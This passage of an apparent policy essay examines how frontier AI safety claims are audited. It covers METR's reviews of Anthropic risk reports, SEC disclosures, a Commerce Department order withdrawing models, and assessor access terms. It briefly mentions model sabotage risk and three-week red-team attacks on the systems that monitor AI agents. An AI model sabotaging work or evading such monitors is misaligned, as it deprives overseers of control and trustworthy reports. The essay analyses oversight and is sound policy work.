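Approval worked best where officials and manufacturers agreed on what to measure, and AI testers still have no such agreement. In a stent trial, for example, researchers can count deaths, heart attacks and arteries that close again, and statisticians can work out how many patients the trial needs.

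A safeguard is also harder to test statistically than a stent. If a safeguard blocks all 600 of a random sample of requests, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.5 percent of requests of that kind (three divided by the number of trials). Doctors might accept that failure rate for a stent, but an attacker can keep trying, and at that rate 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. Attackers also do not send random requests, so the sample may reveal nothing about how the safeguard handles their methods.

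Frontier AI therefore only partly meets this condition in 2026. Most experts would agree that skilled attackers should test a safeguard, but they would not agree on what result is good enough.

### A stable product

An aircraft design stays much the same for years, and the FAA can investigate one crash and order a repair to the whole fleet. AI models have the advantage that every copy is identical, so no single copy can have a defect like the missing door-plug bolts. An official with access to a model's files could also compute a digital fingerprint of them and use it later to check that the developer had not substituted another version, as PIP did with its gel.

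The software around a model can still change daily, and developers often replace the model itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each conclusion to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. The same rule would suit certificates, but they would lapse often, and officials would have to decide which changes were too small to matter.

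The 737 MAX is a warning for regulators deciding whether a revised AI model needs new approval. If a rule treated revised models as minor updates, developers would be tempted to describe large changes as small ones. Reopening the whole approval for every change would discourage them from fixing faults quickly. After decades, the FAA is still revising its own rule for changed aircraft.

### A regulator that understands the product

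The FAA misunderstood MCAS despite having experienced engineers and a long history with Boeing. An AI regulator would start with fewer experienced engineers and a shorter history with the companies it oversees. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft and medical software. It estimates, as a rough first approximation, that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

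Stein and colleagues recommend that public officials be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could check a company's management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. This would reduce the number of officials needed, but those officials would need the expertise that is hardest to find. The European Union's AI Office is still new to enforcement, and the United States has no regulator with similar powers.

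Expertise was also not enough for the 737 MAX, because Boeing's simulator result never reached the people who could have interpreted it. Well before any regulator is ready to approve AI models, lawmakers could require developers to hand over test results that contradict their safety claims. The duty would need a penalty for concealment and protection for employees who report it, and an auditor would have to check the developer's records periodically for omitted results.

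## What has happened when AI developers' safety claims were challenged

The record of challenges to AI developers' safety claims is much shorter than the record for aircraft makers or banks. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and these make up most of the record. METR could criticise the reports, but Anthropic could decide how to respond. The federal government used a far stronger power in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

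### METR's early reviews

The earliest review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. Both organizations revised their documents during the process, when mistakes are easiest to correct because few people have relied on them yet. METR thought the exercise came close to the scrutiny it hoped to see, but admitted that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

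Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated February 11 and a later one received on March 3, and published its findings on March 12. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, but until then readers were relying on the older text. It promised a new review if any further change affected its opinion.

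The May 2026 review was harsher. It dealt with automated research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI. Anthropic had rated the danger from this as low in its February 2026 Risk Report, and on May 8 METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

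The fault resembles the one in the invalid safeguard test. METR showed that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish that the danger was low, but did not show that the danger was high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considers Anthropic's planned changes to the report and keeps the same view. The report also depended heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see, such as internal test results, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

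Anthropic wrote in its next Risk Report that it had changed its threshold for automated research. The threshold now covers the pace of progress as well as full automation, which addresses METR's complaint about what the February argument missed. The review may have prompted the change, though Anthropic could have had other reasons.

In that next report, published on August 14, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier. It also raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to "low". An auditor who had attacked the filters during those eleven months might have found the gap sooner, but probably not by only reading the company's description of them.

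### Just under a factor of two

The longest dispute concerned one number in the August report. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the threshold behind it. Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects that AI is doubling the pace of progress. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even faster progress.

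Anthropic told the public in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two overall still seemed plausible to it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

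METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration but agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, according to an Associated Press story carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed its threshold by July 15. The criticism was therefore about emphasis and omitted doubt, and nobody showed that the published sentence was false.

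METR spent about 11 weeks on the wider investigation, from mid-August to late October. It examined scores for unreleased models, data on training and spending, internal surveys and Anthropic's own analyses, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

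One main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Since October 2025 the company's models had improved on it about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best estimate from all the evidence was a doubling of the pace by October 2026, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

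Other researchers could question these results only in part. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. One recent model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that the test scores supported an acceleration of only about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they cannot see that evidence, which might answer Ord's objection.

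METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that an explanation of the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger.

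That is a serious reason, and a neutral official might have made some of the same cuts. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public while it was deciding how much of the evidence behind a criticism of its own report people could read. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A committee could then check whether Anthropic had removed only what would help its rivals, without publishing the removed material.

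### Whether Anthropic corrected the August report

METR published its criticism on November 5, 83 days after the August report. McCandlish replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company analysis in the coming weeks that would include where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy. According to Zinner, the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page on November 12 was still the August report.

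Anthropic did change what it told investors. In the prospectus for its share offering, filed on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" its research threshold. On November 10 it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

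Anthropic did not concede that the August report was wrong when it made the last change. It based the change on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But a customer who read only the August report and the system card would not have learned of the change.

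Basing a safety rule on expectations is sensible, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. But expectations are harder to audit than results. METR could examine past scores, whereas the new decision depends on forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing material that included forecasts for future models. Anthropic has not said publicly which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

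### What securities law added

Anthropic's November 2 revision acknowledged that late detection, which the first version had treated as a possibility, had already happened. Securities law encourages this kind of correction. Facebook paid the SEC for describing a known misuse of data as only a possibility. If Anthropic had sold shares on the basis of the first version, investors who lost money might have sued over the omission.

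Outsiders cannot yet say who prompted the revisions. SEC staff had been reviewing confidential drafts since June 1, and they often ask companies to support their claims or say more about risks. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) cautions that not every change in a filing results from an SEC comment. The company's lawyers may have asked for the new wording, or new data may have arrived. METR may also have influenced the changes, since Anthropic would have read METR's draft while deciding on the redactions. The SEC publishes its letters only some weeks after a review, so any it wrote should appear after early December.

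Securities law protects people who buy shares, and a company can often satisfy it by adding warnings. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might discover new abilities in a model only after deployment, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. This warning informs shareholders about a possible cost but gives a hospital or a bank little help in deciding whether to rely on a particular safeguard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company played down the dangers considerably and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Securities law may have improved one paragraph about research speed without producing a full account of the risks.

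### The plans that follow from the threshold

Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do after it meets the threshold. It intends to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious conduct by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models share its aims. Its own testers should become better at breaking its safeguards than all participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

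By contrast, Anthropic presents some stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them on its own. In the November filing, it said it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. An investor could therefore learn that Anthropic had passed a warning point, but not what would change inside the company or by when.

California might have some power here, because SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own safety framework. If Anthropic had promised to finish a particular measure before reaching the threshold and had not done so, the attorney general could bring a case. An aim without a date would be much harder to enforce, and the recommendations to the industry would probably be unenforceable.

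A case about the August number would be weaker. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's sentence matched its own central estimate, and METR accepted that the risk was low. The state would have to argue that a reasonable reader needed to know how close the private figure was to two, and overcome the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Attorney General Bonta's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relied on older, general laws rather than SB 53.

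### What auditors may see and publish

METR's terms with Anthropic have changed quickly. When Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, Anthropic could veto publication, though the reviewers expected different terms in future. Anthropic announced new terms on October 15, giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. It can still require narrow redactions but can no longer veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

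In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. Each organisation has an agreed scope and decides what to publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the assessors see | What the developer may remove | Veto or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review | Anthropic could veto it |
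| METR's November 2026 study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data, the private risk report and staff interviews | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose the redactions | METR reported no veto |
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Access much like an employee's | Narrow redactions | No veto |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay |

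The loss of the veto matters more than the list of redactions, because a developer with a veto can hide the existence of a dispute. If it can only redact, readers can still see that something is missing. Delaying publication falls between the two. If OpenAI replaces its models every two months and asks for a two-month delay, the public may not read about a fault until most customers have stopped using the model. An assessor can refuse such a request, but may hesitate to annoy a company whose cooperation it needs.

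The terms also leave open how much the developers will let assessors test for themselves. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and in October 2026 a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Two people working for three weeks is a small expense for a frontier developer, so a developer could not easily argue that a proper test of the safeguard in the earlier example would cost too much.

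Giving assessors access also creates security risks. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Someone trying to steal a developer's secrets might find a small nonprofit easier to attack than the developer, so some limits on what assessors can take away are reasonable. Illinois will allow similar limits when its compulsory audits begin.

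METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, which removes the pressure from fees that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August. The companies do give it free use of their models, and it still depends on them for access. It now works inside two rival companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect the checks on both.

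### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The strongest action against a developer did not begin with an audit. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order concerning foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them. They returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. By comparison, METR took more than two months to publish its criticism of the February report and almost three to publish its criticism of the August one.

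The best argument for what the department did is the need for speed. If officials had learned that foreign attackers could use the models to break into computer networks, waiting for a corrected statement would have made little sense, and publishing the details might have helped the attackers. Critics can accept this and still object that, as Third Way pointed out, the government restored access without explaining what had changed to make the model safe. A developer cannot learn from such an order what to do differently next time, whereas Boeing knew what it had to fix before the 737 MAX could fly again.

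The case therefore provides little evidence about the safety claims themselves. The department published no finding that a particular statement by Anthropic was wrong, and no standard that the models had failed. The risk may have fallen because of something Anthropic did, officials may have decided they had overestimated it, or they may have given in to complaints from customers.

### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

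A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that the government had in practice created a licensing system.

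Defenders can reply that a company remains free to refuse a request, and that confidential testing gives officials evidence about a model before the public can misuse it. But a company that has watched its rival Anthropic lose two models for 19 days has good reason to agree, regardless of the order's terms on licences. A formal licensing law would at least specify what the company must submit, how long officials have to answer and where it can appeal.

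The secrecy makes this worse. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some details of the tests must stay secret, since a list of questions would help a developer train its model to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing models, the deadlines or the number of releases that officials have asked companies to limit. The SEC keeps its letters private during a review and publishes them later, which is one way to separate the two.

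The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and the companies signed in September 2026, deals with auditors more directly. The six developers that agreed to hire outside auditors must do so, and form internal safety teams, by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may have to begin with the developer's own rules, as auditors in Illinois will. A company could also meet both deadlines and ignore its auditor's findings, because the deadlines cover only hiring and standards.

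### The risk of political use

Officials who can stop a model can use that power to punish a company they dislike. An outsider could look for signs of this by comparing how the government treats models of similar ability. In June 2026 the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order. The difference might reflect how dangerous the models were, how willing each company was to cooperate, or each company's relations with the administration. Because officials published no criteria, the facts fit all three explanations.

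Critics can object to an unexplained order without proving a political motive. A company that fears such an order may keep quiet about government policy, or may hesitate to report a dangerous ability in its own model if the report could be used against it. That hesitation would also damage audits, which depend on staff speaking frankly. NDTV reported that the government was meanwhile encouraging developers to police themselves on safety. Developers had to guess when self-policing would stop being enough.

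Officials can also use disclosure powers for political ends, though less easily. An official could repeatedly demand one company's records or leak an embarrassing finding. The company would lose time and reputation, but customers could still use its models while it complained. An order to withdraw a model takes effect before anyone has heard the argument against it. That risk is a reason to require a prompt hearing and published grounds for such orders, as the FRONTIER Act would. It is a weaker reason to deny officials the power to issue them, because officials already have export controls and have shown that they will use them.

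### How much so few cases can show

The published reviews are a sample biased in developers' favor. METR reviewed Anthropic because Anthropic let it in, and a developer that invites no reviewers faces no public dispute. The terms some reviewers worked under add to the bias. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but did not. If a developer had vetoed a review under similar terms, the public would probably not know that the review existed.

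It is also hard to tell whether a challenge caused what followed. Anthropic changed its research threshold after METR's criticism in May, and its prospectus after METR's criticism in November, but both times it also had new data and its own reasons to reconsider. The November criticism came in the week of Anthropic's initial public offering, so the company may have been more careful than it, or another developer, would be in an ordinary month.

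The June withdrawal raises the opposite problem. The government acted quickly and the models became available again, but outsiders don't know what harm the order prevented, if any, or how the interruption affected customers. A second case with published reasons would be more useful than several without them.

None of the reviews involved a developer that refused to cooperate. Anthropic gave METR data and staff time, and the two agreed on the overall level of risk. The arguments for orders and vetoes mainly concern a company that knows its safeguard is weak, has a rival close behind and will not fix the safeguard unless forced to. METR's good relations with Anthropic are not evidence of how such a company would behave.
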